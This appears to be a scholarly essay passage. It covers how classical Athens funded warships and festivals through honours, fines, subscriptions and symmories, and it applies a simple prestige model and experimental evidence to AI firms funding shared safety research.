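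A simple calculation shows how honours and penalties worked together. Suppose that a man who refuses to serve avoids the ship's cost of 5,100 drachmas but might have to pay the fine. If he cares only about money, he will refuse if he thinks the chance of having to pay the fine is below 51 per cent. If he also values the public credit for serving at 1,000 drachmas, the net cost of serving falls to 4,100, and he will refuse only if he thinks the chance is below 41 per cent. Each additional 1,000 drachmas' worth of honour lets the city manage with enforcement that is ten percentage points less certain.

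Athens may have needed that help. Gabrielsen describes an "astonishing degree of leniency" towards trierarchs who owed the navy money, often large sums that stayed unpaid for years. Conon son of Timotheus faced claims of 34,923 drachmas over fifteen years for lost or damaged ships and gear. Even a large fine was a weaker threat if a rich man could leave it unpaid for a decade. Making the scrutinising official liable for the fine looks like an attempt to deal with this problem.

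The wreaths and the fine also affected different people. The contest sped up the few trierarchs who could win a wreath. A trierarch whose hull needed a month's repairs had no chance of coming third, so the wreaths gave him no reason to hurry, but he still had to meet the deadline to avoid the fine.

Athens had tried something similar around 360 BC. The first trierarch to have his ship ready would get a crown, and those who were late would be put in chains and tried. Demosthenes won the crown, and rival trierarchs disputed the award before the Council. In the speech he wrote for the hearing, he warned the councillors that if they let clever speakers decide who got crowns, trierarchs would do the work as cheaply as possible and spend the savings on advocates. He was defending his own prize, but the risk was real. The losers found grounds to object even though a ship's arrival at a jetty is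 about as easy to judge as any public service could be.

### Giving without an appointment

The Athenians could also raise money without appointing anyone. In an *epidosis*, or public subscription, officials explained to the Assembly what the city needed and invited people to contribute. Willing donors stood up and named a sum, while others kept quiet or slipped out. Officials then displayed the names and amounts on tablets in the main public square, in front of the statues of the tribal heroes, until the money arrived.

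The display honoured donors at first, but as the prompt ones paid, it became a list of those who had not. In Isaeus's *On the Estate of Dicaeogenes* (translated 1927), a litigant says that his opponent, Dicaeogenes, promised only 300 drachmas during a war in the 390s, never paid, and ended up on the posted list of defaulters. This is an enemy's account of a single case, so it doesn't show how common default was, but it does show that a man could promise money aloud before the Assembly and still not pay. The litigant mentions no fine, and the shame evidently was not enough to make Dicaeogenes pay.

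Individual gifts could be very large. Pasion, a former slave who had become a rich banker, gave a thousand shields and equipped five triremes, which helped earn him Athenian citizenship. The merchant Chrysippus gave a talent when Alexander the Great marched on Thebes in 335. Historians know of about a hundred public subscriptions from across the Greek world, mainly because cities inscribed them on stone. There is much more evidence about individual gifts than about what whole campaigns raised, and cities were probably more likely to inscribe successful campaigns. The share of its needs that Athens met through such gifts is unknown.

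For foreigners, who would never hold office in Athens, part of the reward was a say in how their names appeared on the city's lists of contributors. Guicharrousse (2021) finds that the way these lists named foreigners varied far more than usual, apparently because the foreigners negotiated it with the city.

Some subscriptions limited how far the rich could outbid each other. Attic Inscriptions Online's *Public subscription for the preservation of the city* translates a later example from the third century BC, in which the Athenians invited citizens and foreign residents to help protect the harvest. They accepted between 50 and 200 drachmas from each contributor and promised to praise the contributors both together and individually. The upper limit stopped a few rich men from taking all the credit, but it also made the money slower to collect. At 200 drachmas each, it took thirty contributors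 to raise a talent, roughly what one trierarch might spend in a year.

Other cities made different choices. Attalus' *Translations of Hellenistic Inscriptions* includes a subscription, apparently from the island of Cos, with gifts ranging from 100 to 7,000 drachmas. The assembly voted on each pledge, and the city inscribed the names of people whose pledges it rejected as well as those it accepted. A rich man who offered an insultingly small amount could therefore be publicly recorded as having had his pledge rejected.

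Subscriptions suited emergencies, but Athens used yearly payments for a long building project. A decree on the same website honours resident foreigners who had paid their share of ten talents for the dockyards and arsenal every year from 347/6 to 323/2, "fully and willingly", as Attalus translates it. This appears to have been a regular tax, so the Athenians were thanking people for willingly paying what they already owed, much as they did with liturgies.

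### Ambition or insurance

Historians disagree about what this shows about motives. David Whitehead, who studied the honorary inscriptions, counts philotimia among the "cardinal virtues" of democratic Athens. On this reading, the city gave its competitive upper class useful things to compete over. Aloumpi broadly agrees, but adds that Athenians always knew the same ambition could turn against them. They had particular reason to worry after the coups of 411 and 404. Lysias's surviving speeches use philotimia and related words only eleven times, and five of those uses are hostile. By the 350s, speakers were freely claiming the quality for themselves.

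Peter Wilson, a historian of the choregia, doubts that Athens ever made philotimia democratic, since most citizens could not afford to compete. Aloumpi replies that Athenian democracy promised political equality but not equal wealth, and that a chorus or a warship benefited people who could not have paid for one. Some Athenians disagreed about the choruses. Aloumpi's answer is convincing as an account of what Athenians said they valued, but it explains less about why a particular man paid.

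Matthew Christ describes rich Athenians as more calculating. In his account, they watched their spending, usually put their own interests first, and used public service to put fellow citizens in their debt. Liddel stresses pressure from the community, and Cecchet cites him for the view that public dedications were a means of coercion. Each monument to a generous man reminded his peers what people expected of them. Cecchet adds the shame of refusing and the fear of an exchange challenge, and concludes that rich men often had little choice about undertaking a liturgy.

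Some speakers admitted that they had served the city partly to protect themselves in future trials. The defendant in another speech by Lysias, the twenty-fifth, had served as trierarch five times. He told the jury that he had spent more than the city required so that they would think better of him and he could defend himself better if he ever got into trouble. In a speech for Polystratos, his son says that the family had served the people well for the same reason and was now asking them to return the favour.

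These admissions are good evidence that the motive existed, because the speakers could easily have claimed a nobler one. They also suggest that jurors did not find the motive offensive. But public service could help a rich man in court only if enough jurors really did admire it, so Christ's account depends on something like the shared values that Whitehead describes.

The two motives should lead to different behaviour when the courts stop offering protection. The speaker of Lysias 25 says he lost that protection under the Thirty, who gave him no credit for his services and honoured those who had done the people most harm. A man who had paid purely for insurance would have stopped paying once such a regime looked likely.

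In a speech by Isocrates, probably from 402 BC, a trierarch says that he and his brother kept their ship in service in the weeks after Aegospotami and paid the crew themselves, while most of their fellow trierarchs thought the city was finished and were hiding what money they had left. Although the Spartan commander Lysander had threatened to kill anyone who brought grain into Athens, the brothers seized grain meant for the Spartans and took it to the Piraeus. If this is true, insurance against future trials is a poor explanation, since there might soon have been no democratic jury left to thank them. But the speaker told this story in court and was asking for gratitude. He could at least point to a crown, which the city had proclaimed in front of the statues of the tribal heroes, where it later posted Dicaeogenes's unpaid promise.

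## When rivalry for status can close a funding gap: a model and the experiments

Whether a trierarch wanted honour or a friendly jury, he expected his spending to bring him a return that a man who paid nothing would not get. The standard economic model of voluntary giving leaves out this return, but it is still the best place to start because it shows how large a funding gap prestige would have to fill.

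### Giving without prestige

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, proved that under very weak assumptions voluntary giving settles at only one level. Moving a little wealth from one contributor to another does not change the total given. Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in *Twenty surprising years of BBV*, list other results that surprised economists at the time. For example, if a government taxes each giver a fixed sum and spends the money on the same good, their gifts fall by the full amount of the tax. Somebody who planned to give $100 and then pays $30 in tax gives $70, because they care only about how much of the good there is and how much money they have left.

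Harbaugh (1998) points out in *What do donations buy?* that if people cared only about total funding, government spending would displace almost all private giving, only the richest would contribute, and average gifts would approach zero. None of these is common. *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods* (1986) likewise calls for a fresh look at donors' motives because the usual assumption has untenable implications. Harbaugh proposes that a gift gives the donor two things besides the good itself. One is private satisfaction, or a "warm glow", and the other is prestige, which the donor gets only if other people learn about the gift.

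### Five firms and a shared good

A small model with invented numbers shows what prestige can add. Suppose that n firms benefit from the same shared safety research, and that each firm's payoff is

a·ln(G) − g + s·(g − the others' average gift)

Here g is the firm's own gift, G is the total from all the firms, and a measures how much a firm values the research. The logarithm makes each extra dollar less useful than the last, so going from $100 million to $200 million is worth as much as going from $200 million to $400 million. The number s is the dollar value of the prestige a firm earns for each dollar it gives. Prestige is relative, so a firm gains standing only by giving more than the others. The idea comes from *A Social Exchange Approach to Voluntary Cooperation* (Hollander, 1990), which explains cooperation by the desire for social approval.

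If a firm gives one more dollar, it gains a/G from the extra research and s in prestige, and it loses the dollar. It therefore keeps giving until a/G + s = 1, which means that the total settles at

G = a/(1 − s)

The efficient total for the firms as a group maximizes the sum of their payoffs. The prestige terms cancel out in that sum, because the other firms lose whatever standing one firm gains. An extra dollar is worth n·a/G to the group and costs one dollar, so the efficient total is n·a. Prestige brings the firms to exactly this level when s = 1 − 1/n.

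The table is for five firms, with a set at $100 million. The last column compares the firms' combined payoff with what it would be without prestige.

| Prestige per dollar (s) | Total given | Change in the firms' combined payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | none |
| 0.5 | $200 million | +$247 million |
| 0.8 | $500 million (efficient) | +$405 million |
| 0.9 | $1,000 million | +$251 million |
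| 0.95 | $2,000 million | −$402 million |

If the firms give equal amounts, each gives $20 million without prestige and $40 million when s is 0.5. Rivalry therefore doubles the amount of research, even though no firm gains standing over another.

Too much rivalry wastes the firms' money. When s rises from 0.8 to 0.9, they spend another $500 million on research that is worth only $347 million to them. At 0.95 they would be better off with no prestige at all. These calculations leave out the research's value to everyone else, however. If the public values the research as much as the five firms together do, the efficient total is $1 billion, which is what the firms spend when s is 0.9.

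The s needed to reach the efficient total rises with the number of firms, from 0.5 for two firms to 0.95 for twenty. It rises because more firms benefit from each dollar, while the firm that gives the dollar gets no more for it.

### When giving helps a competitor

Sharing safety work can cost a firm more than the money it spends. A published method may help a rival, and engineers who maintain a free testing tool are not working on the product. Let c stand for this competitive cost per dollar given. The total becomes

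G = a/(1 + c − s)

If c is 0.5 and there is no prestige, the firms give only $67 million. If s is also 0.5, the total returns to $100 million, the same as with neither competition nor prestige. A prize of this strength doubled giving in the simpler case, but here it only offsets the loss from competition.

How much prestige the firms need depends on what kind of cost c is. If one firm's loss is another's gain, as when a customer moves to a competitor in the group, the efficient total is still $500 million. Reaching it requires an s of 1.3, which means a firm must earn prestige worth $1.30 for every dollar it gives. If the cost is a real waste of resources, the efficient total falls to $333 million and the required s is 1.2.

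If two projects would bring it equal credit, a firm competing for status will fund the one that helps its rivals less.

### What the model leaves out

The formula gives the total but is a poor guide to who pays. If the firms are identical, any division of the total is an equilibrium. If one firm has an s of 0.5 and the other four don't care about prestige, that firm gives $200 million and the others give nothing. Real firms have limited budgets and would probably not split the total so unevenly.

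The model also keeps one of the older theory's unrealistic features. If a foundation gives $50 million to the same research, the firms cut their own gifts by $50 million, whatever the value of s. This happens because each dollar of prestige is worth the same to them however much they already have. If prestige became less valuable as a firm gained more of it, outside money would displace less of the firms' giving.

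The model also has more basic omissions. Prestige depends only on the amount spent, so a wasted dollar earns as much as a well-spent one. The model assumes that everybody can see who gave what. It also treats safety as the only way to win prestige, when a firm may also gain standing by building a more capable product. If a dollar spent on the product also earns prestige, only the extra prestige from a dollar spent on safety counts in favour of the safety work.

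Finally, the modeller simply chooses the value of s. *Social Approval, Competition, and Cooperation* criticises Hollander on similar grounds, because he argued that approval promotes cooperation when people value it enough but did not define the settings in which they are likely to value it that much. Economists have several explanations for why people value approval.

### Why a gift might earn prestige

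Glazer and Konrad (1996), in *A Signaling Explanation for Charity*, suggest that many donors give to show how rich they are. A gift can work as a costly signal, an act that is credible evidence of a quality because it is too expensive for people without that quality. An Athenian with twenty talents could afford a warship far more easily than one with four, so a man who paid for ships year after year was probably very rich.

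This explanation fits gifts of money better than other kinds of giving. Bénabou and Tirole note that giving blood or time should have the opposite effect, because it suggests that the donor's time is worth little. The explanation also doesn't account for why people especially admire anonymous gifts. And it seems weak for a company that publishes its accounts, since anyone can already look up how much money it has.

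Harbaugh focuses more on how charities report gifts. Many list donors by category, such as "Patron" for anyone who gives between $500 and $999, instead of printing exact amounts. He examined a law school that switched to categories and compared the 15 most common gift sizes before and after. A larger share of donors gave each amount that had become the minimum for a category and, with one exception, a smaller share gave each of the other amounts. He compared only two years at one school, so something else could have changed too, but it is hard to see what else would have moved donors to exactly the category minimums.

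Categories can raise more money than exact reporting. Suppose the college receives gifts of $700, $800 and $1,100 under exact reporting, then decides to name only people who give at least $1,000. If the two smaller donors think a listing is worth the extra money, all three give $1,000, and the college collects $3,000 instead of $2,600 even though its most generous donor gives $100 less. If the minimum were $5,000, all three would probably forgo the listing and give less than they did under exact reporting. In Harbaugh's simulations, a well-designed set of categories raised about 15 per cent more than exact reporting.

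The drawback is that donors have little reason to give more once they have reached a category. Cartwright and Patel give the example of the Royal Opera House, which lists donors as Silver Patrons if they give more than £4,950 and as Gold Patrons above £9,050. A gift of £8,000 therefore earns no more recognition than one of £5,000. Harbaugh also expects competition between charities to narrow the categories, because donors will go elsewhere if they can get similar recognition for less. He thinks colleges can set their categories so far apart because they have no rivals for their own graduates' attention.

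### How a reward can spoil a good name

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, from *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), a person may do a good deed out of some mixture of concern for the cause, desire for a material reward, and desire for a good reputation. Observers can see the deed but have to guess the motives. If there is a reward, they have more reason to suspect that the person did it for the reward.

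In the simplest case, the weight that observers give to public spirit when they judge a good deed is

1/(1 + y²θ²)

where y is the size of the reward and θ measures how much people differ in their love of money compared with how much they differ in public spirit. If θ is 1, the weight is 1 when there is no reward, a half when y is 1, and a fifth when y is 2. The reward also makes the giver look greedier, which reduces the benefit to reputation further.

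The five-firm model shows how this could backfire. Suppose s is 0.5, so the firms give $200 million, and a government then refunds 20 cents of every dollar. If the refund makes their generosity look calculated and halves the prestige they earn, so that s is 0.25, the total falls to 100/(1 − 0.2 − 0.25), or about $182 million, even though the government is paying part of it. If nobody could see what the firms gave, s would be 0 and the same refund would raise giving from $100 million to $125 million.

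Bénabou and Tirole's best evidence comes from an experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson, who asked 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. Without payment, 52 per cent of women and 28 per cent of men agreed. When the researchers offered about $7, 30 per cent of women and 37 per cent of men agreed, though the rise among men could be due to chance. When people could pass the money on to a charity, 53 per cent of women and 33 per cent of men agreed. Bénabou and Tirole think women had more to lose from seeming uncaring. If women were more generous on average, that would explain why more of them agreed without payment, but not why payment put them off. The experiment did not measure anyone's concern for reputation, though, so Bénabou and Tirole's explanation is plausible but unproven.

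Publicity has a similar problem. It generally encourages good deeds, but if some people care much more than others about being admired, observers begin to suspect that donors want applause. Charities competing for donors can make this worse by offering them sacrifices that look impressive without increasing the supply of the public good. An AI developer could likewise choose an expensive safety gesture over a cheaper, more useful one.

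The prestige of a gift also depends on how many others give. When almost every firm contributes, the few that refuse attract shame, and each new contributor increases the pressure on the rest. When hardly any firms contribute, giving earns them distinction, which shrinks with each new contributor. So s can rise or fall as more firms contribute, though the five-firm model keeps it fixed.

### Experiments on recognition

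One experiment tested publicity and payment together. At Princeton, 161 undergraduates had five minutes to press two keys alternately, and each pair of presses earned money for a charity. The experimenters randomly assigned each student to the American Red Cross, which most Princeton students liked, or the National Rifle Association, which most did not. Some students worked in private, while others had to tell the room afterwards how much they had raised. Some also had a chance of earning the same amount for themselves, and if they worked in public, they had to reveal this too.

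Without personal pay, students working for the Red Cross averaged 517 pairs of presses in private and 900 in public. Pay raised the private average to 737. In public, the average with pay was 814, which was not significantly different from 900. Students who got a large bonus for pressing as fast as they could averaged 1,290, so physical limits don't explain why pay didn't raise the public average.

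For the Rifle Association, publicity had no significant effect on students who earned nothing for themselves. This matters for any scheme based on honour because it suggests that people work harder in front of an audience only when the audience approves of the cause. A follow-up at an MIT gym, where 151 people cycled for charity, also found that personal pay increased effort in private but not in public. The follow-up is weaker evidence because the researchers introduced the pay in the later weeks instead of assigning it at random.

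These students wanted to look good, but they were not competing for rank. *Does competition affect giving?* (Duffy and Kornienko, 2010) tested rivalry more directly with 60 undergraduates in Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, a student divided $10 between themselves and an unknown student in another room. The students sat in groups of five, and after each round the experimenter wrote a ranking on the blackboard. The experimenter ranked some groups by how much each student had given, others by how much each had kept, and a control group at random. Students appeared in the rankings under code letters and could recognise only their own. A high rank earned no money.

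The average gift was $2.59 when people were ranked by generosity, $1.37 when they were ranked at random, and $0.74 when they were ranked by earnings, which rewarded keeping the money. The difference between the earnings and random rankings was statistically significant, but the difference between the generosity and random rankings was only marginally significant.

The timing further weakens the case for generosity rankings. In the first round, before anyone had seen a ranking, students who knew they would be ranked by generosity already gave $3.00 on average, compared with $1.25 in the control group. Their gifts held up for a few rounds and then declined. Duffy and Kornienko suggest that some students stopped competing because they could only reach the top by giving money away, whereas in the earnings ranking a student could win and get richer at the same time. Half of all students gave the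 same amount in every round and apparently ignored the rankings.

This is a warning for anyone who hopes to rank AI developers by their generosity. Developers already compete for customers and revenue, where coming first is profitable, and a safety ranking would have to compete with that for their attention. Other experiments suggest that commercial rivalry can itself make people less generous. In Ghana, people who had competed for very unequal pay became less cooperative in a later task, but competition with less at stake did not have this effect.

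Karlan and McConnell (2012), in *Hey Look at Me*, tested recognition on real donors. Student volunteers telephoned 4,168 people who had previously given to Dwight Hall, a service club at Yale, and asked each for $100. They told a random three quarters that the club's newsletter would name people who gave above a certain amount. Among those not told about the newsletter, 11 per cent gave. Mentioning it raised this by 2.7 percentage points. The share giving at least $100, the minimum for a listing, rose by 1.8 points from 5.7 per cent. The sample is large and the calls resembled ordinary fundraising, so this is the best evidence here that recognition has a useful, though modest, effect outside a laboratory.

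Donors might want their names in print for a less selfish reason, which is to encourage others to give. To test this, Karlan and McConnell ran a second experiment in which 94 students decided three times how to divide $5 between themselves and a health charity. In every session, the experimenter wrote the students' names and second gifts on a board. In some sessions she did this before the third decision, when a generous example could still influence others, and in the rest afterwards. Students gave only 13 cents more when they could set an example, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

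Karlan and McConnell conclude that recognition works mainly because people want to look good. Their result is consistent with this, but the experiment was too small to be conclusive. The standard error on the 13 cents was 22 cents, so the true effect could easily be 50 cents, a tenth of the money each student had to divide. A wish to lead by example could also matter more among a few large companies that watch one another closely than among students who may never meet again.

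These results can be roughly compared with the five-firm model, in which prestige has to multiply giving by five to close the gap. Publicity multiplied effort for the Red Cross by about 1.7, and the generosity ranking produced gifts 1.9 times as large as the random ranking did. The Yale newsletter increased the number of donors by about a quarter. In the model, these increases would correspond to s values of roughly 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, all well short of the 0.8 needed to close the gap. The comparison is loose, since pressing keys for the Red Cross is very different from funding research that a firm will use itself, but it suggests that recognition can increase giving substantially and still leave most of a large gap unfilled.

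### From people to companies

All the donors in these experiments were individuals, and the laboratory studies at Princeton, Pittsburgh and Yale used students and small sums. There is much less evidence about companies. Harbaugh mentions that many firms match their employees' charitable gifts, which he finds hard to explain unless some of the prestige spreads to the firm or to other staff. He adds that college reports usually list the matching companies separately from the graduates who gave, so that both get credit. This makes it plausible that companies want recognition, but it doesn't show how much more they give because of it.

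A company probably wants recognition mainly for its practical benefits. Harbaugh allows for such benefits to individuals too. For example, a lawyer who gives to their old college may get referrals from fellow graduates. An AI developer with a good name for safety might find it easier to recruit researchers, win cautious customers or reassure regulators. These benefits could be worth far more than a listing in a newsletter, so the value of s for a company could be higher than anything in the experiments. That value could also disappear quickly if customers stopped caring about safety.

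The theory of spoiled motives may apply less to companies than to people. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a reward damages a person's reputation because observers are unsure how greedy the person is. If everyone already assumes that a company is after profit, a tax credit or government grant will not make it look much worse, but its gifts will also be weak evidence of public spirit. Payment is therefore most likely to backfire for a developer that has persuaded people it puts safety ahead of profit, because it has the most reputation to lose.

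Companies also differ from both students and Athenians in who pays for the honour. A liturgist who overspent on a chorus used up his own estate, but an executive who wins praise for a company's safety research spends the shareholders' money. The executive therefore gets the praise at little personal cost, and the shareholders have a reason to keep the budget small.

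## Why the navy moved to lists and shared charges

Sponsoring a warship was the most expensive liturgy, and between about 407 and 340 BC the Athenians repeatedly changed how they paid for the fleet. They went from one sponsor per ship to two, then to a fixed body of 1,200 contributors, and finally to a graded charge under which the richest 300 paid the most. Individual sponsors continued to pay for festival choruses until about 316.

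### From one sponsor to a syndicate

The Athenians began to let two men share a ship around 407, near the end of a long war with Sparta. Canevaro attributes this to the expense. Gabrielsen cites two men who paid 2,000 and 2,400 drachmas for their shares, while men who ran ships alone averaged from 2,666 to 5,142 a year. But sharing also required twice as many trierarchs. Allowing for the two-year rest between turns, 100 ships needed a pool of about 300 men serving alone, or 600 serving in pairs.

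In 378/7 the Athenians reorganised the eisphora, the war tax on property. Nobody knows how many men had paid it before then (estimates run from 1,000 to 6,000) or whether they had paid in proportion to their wealth. The reform divided the payers into 100 symmories of about 15 men each. The Assembly set a rate, and each symmory owed its part of the total. The payers' assessed property totalled about 6,000 talents in the 350s, so a levy of 1 per cent would have raised 60 talents, or 3,600 drachmas from each symmory. An average member's share would have been 240 drachmas, about a twentieth of the cost of an expensive trierarchy. Rich men mentioned their eisphora payments in court, but they could not win prizes for them.

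The fleet still depended on finding individual trierarchs, and the dockyard lists suggest that the city ran short of them. In the oldest surviving list of the century (IG II2 1604), which Gabrielsen dates to 378/7, more than half the ships have no trierarch. *The Date of IG II2 1604* (2013) argues for 379/8, before war broke out. If so, many ships may have lacked a trierarch simply because they weren't needed, which would make the list weaker evidence of a shortage. The argument is partly circular, since the small number of allotted ships is one reason for choosing the earlier date. But the list also mentions a trireme that a man from Chios had borrowed, which supports the earlier date because it fits the negotiations that founded Athens' new naval league.

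The list for 373 is stronger evidence of a shortage of trierarchs. Athens sent out a large expedition that year, and twenty ships, a little under a quarter of its effective force, had no trierarch.

Sharing a ship also did little to protect a trierarch from a costly campaign. Gabrielsen's *The Impact of the Navy on the Athenian Democracy and the Economy* describes the case of Apollodorus, the son of the banker Pasion, who shared a trierarchy in 362. Few of the rowers conscripted for his ship turned up, and those who did were unfit. He mortgaged his property, hired better men with large bonuses and fitted out the ship with his own gear. His crews deserted three times for better pay, and he had to hire replacements. According to George Cawkwell's *Athenian naval power in the fourth century* (1984), he served seventeen months instead of twelve because his successor refused to relieve him on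 time. The Assembly gave him a vote of praise and a public dinner.

### Twelve hundred names

In 358/7 a politician called Periander passed a law that extended the symmory system to warships. It made 1,200 men liable and divided them into 20 symmories of about 60, and the city allotted its ships to these groups. Some historians think these were the same symmories that paid the eisphora. Canevaro thinks they were separate, because the numbers differ and some men who paid the eisphora were not rich enough for the trierarchy.

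The men in a symmory split the cost of each ship. The orator Hyperides gives six or seven as the usual number of contributors. Demosthenes gives sixteen, which Canevaro considers an exaggeration. The table shows what each man would owe if they divided a one-talent bill equally.

| Arrangement | Men per ship | Drachmas each |
|---|---|---|
| Before about 407 | 1 | 6,000 |
| Shared trierarchy | 2 | 3,000 |
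| After 358/7, on Hyperides' lower figure | 6 | 1,000 |
| After 358/7, on Demosthenes' figure | 16 | 375 |

Many of the 1,200 men on the list were exempt from paying. Leptines' law against exemptions, passed soon after Periander's, was meant to address this. Demosthenes told the court that it would add thirty liturgists at most, since so few men held an exemption as an honour. Canevaro thinks Demosthenes was misleading the jury, and that the law also abolished the rest periods that men earned by serving.

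The surviving quotations support this reading. In them, the law's purpose is to make the wealthiest perform the liturgies, and nothing limits the law to honorary exemptions. Demosthenes also reports an argument that rich men were getting richer while they "rested", a word that would not describe men with permanent exemptions.

Canevaro estimates that about 250 men might be trierarchs in a given year, another 500 might be resting after serving in the previous two years, and 100 might be resting after a festival liturgy. That leaves 350 of the 1,200 to fill about 100 festival liturgies, before subtracting orphans, heiresses and men with honorary exemptions. Ending the rest periods would have made some 600 men available again, twenty times as many as Demosthenes admitted. The estimate depends on trierarchs earning a rest even when their ships stayed in the dockyard, and Canevaro calls such reconstructions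 quite speculative.

Demosthenes defended honorary exemptions with the example of Leucon, the ruler of Bosporus on the Black Sea, who by his account supplied Athens with 400,000 measures of grain a year. This was misleading too, since the law covered only liturgies and Leucon did not live in Athens. But Demosthenes had a point about trust, because if a city takes back an honour when money is short, the next benefactor has less reason to value one. The court repealed the law.

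In 354 Demosthenes told the Assembly that about 800 of the 1,200 men on the navy list were exempt or ineligible, which left only 400. He proposed to list 2,000 men, so that 1,200 would remain after the exemptions. He also wanted each man to pay in proportion to his wealth, but the Assembly turned him down.

In 340, at the start of a war with Philip II of Macedon, Demosthenes had enough support to pass a law that put most of the cost on the richest 300. Some historians think the law freed everyone else, but Gabrielsen argues from the dockyard records that all 1,200 stayed liable and the 300 paid more.

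Suppose five men with four talents each and one man with twenty talents share a bill of one talent. If they split it equally, each pays 1,000 drachmas, which is over 4 per cent of a smaller fortune and less than 1 per cent of the large one. If they pay in proportion to wealth, each gives 2.5 per cent, so the five pay 600 drachmas apiece and the richest man pays 3,000. The 300 objected to paying more. Demosthenes said they offered him bribes to drop the proposal and then attacked it in court. Another orator, Dinarchus, accused Demosthenes of taking money to rewrite it at every meeting of the Assembly.

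### Whether pooling weakened the honour

Demosthenes thought the syndicates had let rich men take credit for ships that other people paid for. In *Against Meidias* he complained that these men collected a talent from their fellow contributors, hired a contractor to run the ship for the same amount, and so paid nothing themselves, unlike the trierarchs of his youth.

Foster's *The Trierarchy, Financial Syndication, and Impersonal Intermediation* defends these arrangements as a reasonable way to manage risk. The cost of running a ship varied a great deal from year to year. Suppose it is 3,000 drachmas in a good year and 8,000 in a bad one, with equal odds. Six contributors sharing the cost would each pay 500 drachmas in a good year and 1,333 in a bad one, or 917 on average. If a contractor took the ship for 6,000, each would pay 1,000, which is 83 drachmas more than the average, in exchange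 for a fixed cost.

Now suppose the trierarch collects 1,200 drachmas from each of the other five and pays nothing himself. Demosthenes would call this fraud, but Foster would call the thousand drachmas he saves a fee for finding the contractor and staying legally responsible if the contractor failed. The trierarch could even face prosecution for deserting his post. The contributors belonged to the same small class of men who served as trierarchs, so they had a good idea of what a ship ought to cost, which would have limited how much he could overcharge them.

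This explains well why contributors tolerated the practice, but it does not show that the trierarch deserved honour for it. Foster accepts that such men's philotimia may be suspect. The dockyard records still named one trierarch for each ship, or occasionally two. A man who paid 1,000 drachmas towards a ship listed under someone else's name had much less to show a jury than a man who had commanded his own.

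Trierarchs were already hiring contractors before pooling began. The pair who paid 4,000 drachmas to have their ship run for them did so before Periander's law, and Gabrielsen thinks the practice may go back to the early fourth century. It separated paying for a ship from risking one's life on it, which the trierarchy had combined. Trierarchs looked for the lowest bidder. Gabrielsen describes contractors who systematically raided shipping and seized people, which could provoke reprisals, and says that the city did little to stop them. A contractor who expected plunder could presumably afford to bid low, so the price was a poor measure of the full burden on Athens, including any reprisals.

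Trierarchs could still compete for honour, as the wreaths of 325/4 show. But the wreaths were for getting a ship to the pier on time, which a trierarch could do with other men's money.

### The dispute over late fleets

Historians disagree about how much the shortage of trierarchs harmed Athens. Pritchard blames exchange challenges for delaying the fleet, and argued in 2026 that the navy performed poorly until the reform of 340 made the charges fairer and more men became willing to serve. Gabrielsen, replying the same year, accepts that Athens sometimes ran short of trierarchs but finds no evidence that this delayed its fleets or weakened it at sea.

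His best example is the expedition of 373. Athens had no trierarchs for twenty of its ships, but it still sent sixty others, each with its own trierarch, around the Peloponnese under the general Timotheus. The shortage reduced Athens' reserves but did not stop the fleet. His similar argument from the founding of the new naval league in 378/7 is much weaker if the dockyard list dates from the year before.

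Gabrielsen also looks for delays at other stages of preparing a fleet, and finds only one known case in which a quarrel over equipment threatened to delay a departure. Pritchard cites Apollodorus' lawsuit against the successor who would not relieve him. Gabrielsen rejects this example because the two men were arguing over money and Apollodorus sued only after his service had ended. He seems right about the lawsuit, but the successor had still avoided several months of duty, and the ship stayed at sea only because Apollodorus kept paying for it. Apparently, a fleet could sail on time and still depend on the men who did turn up paying more than their share.

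The navy also lacked equipment, a problem that had little to do with exchange challenges. In 326/5 Athens owned 360 trireme hulls, but according to Gabrielsen it had full sets of oars for only 82.5 per cent of them and mainmasts for 60.8 per cent, or about 219 ships. Officials and former trierarchs had kept much of the missing gear, in some cases for thirty years. One official collected 34 talents from such people, enough to equip 94 ships. Many trierarchs made up for the shortage by bringing their own equipment. The shortage existed well after the reform of 340, which suggests that the reform did not fix the navy's problems.

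Pritchard's argument needs evidence that lawsuits delayed particular fleets, and Gabrielsen shows how little there is. But a few successful expeditions can't establish how punctual Athenian fleets usually were, and the dockyard lists record who was responsible for a ship, not whether it left on time. A 1995 review of Gabrielsen's earlier book, *Financing the Athenian Fleet*, points out that we can't confidently estimate, in any known case, what share of a fleet's costs the rich paid. The reforms are probably the best evidence that the Athenians saw a problem, since they would hardly have kept changing the system if finding payers had been easy.

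### Choruses and warships

In 351 Demosthenes complained that the fleet was always late, whereas everything for the Panathenaea and the Dionysia was ready on time because officials appointed the sponsors well in advance. The comparison was a little unfair, because festivals had fixed dates and needed a known number of sponsors, while an attack could come at any time and responding to it might take 20 ships or 100.

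This difference probably helps explain why festivals kept individual sponsors longer, although no ancient writer gives the reason. Most choruses were also cheap enough for one man to pay for. A contest between choruses needed a winner people could name, because if sixteen men had shared a chorus, its victory would have brought each of them very little glory. Demosthenes suggested symmories for festival liturgies in his speech against Leptines, so the Athenians had considered the idea, but they seem not to have adopted it.

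Some Athenians thought too much of the money went to festivals. In the speech against Leptines, Demosthenes said that festival liturgies gave the spectators a brief pleasure, while naval ones kept the whole city safe. Lycurgus, who managed the city's finances in the 330s, told a jury that men who paid for choruses or bred horses won crowns only for themselves, and that jurors should save their gratitude for those who had paid for warships or walls. He was prosecuting and wanted the jury to ignore the past services of the defendant's supporters, but his distinction between spending that honours the donor and spending that protects the city is still sensible.

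In a year with a Great Panathenaea, private men spent about 23 talents on the two biggest festivals, by Pritchard's estimates. Canevaro cites a modern estimate of 60 ships in service in a quiet year. At the two average yearly costs for a man who served alone, those ships would have cost their trierarchs between 27 and 51 talents. The two festivals therefore cost rich men at least 45 per cent as much as a small fleet did, and perhaps 85 per cent.

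Aristotle wanted democracies to stop rich men from paying for "costly but useless public services" such as choruses and torch races, even when they were willing. His follower Demetrius of Phaleron, who governed Athens from 317 to 307, called the victor's tripod "a last oblation of their wasted livelihood". Thomsen (2024), in *The continuation of a civic obligation?*, quotes both passages and points out that neither man was criticising the trierarchy in them. Aristotle objected partly because choruses took money away from more important things, such as defence.

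Demetrius' remark is weak evidence that choruses ruined many families, since a warship could cost more than even the grandest chorus. Gabrielsen thinks ancient claims that liturgies ruined the rich were mostly partisan exaggeration. But the spending could be wasteful without bankrupting anyone. A sponsor had to outdo the others to win, so he had a reason to keep spending after the audience had stopped noticing the difference.

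### What replaced the choregia

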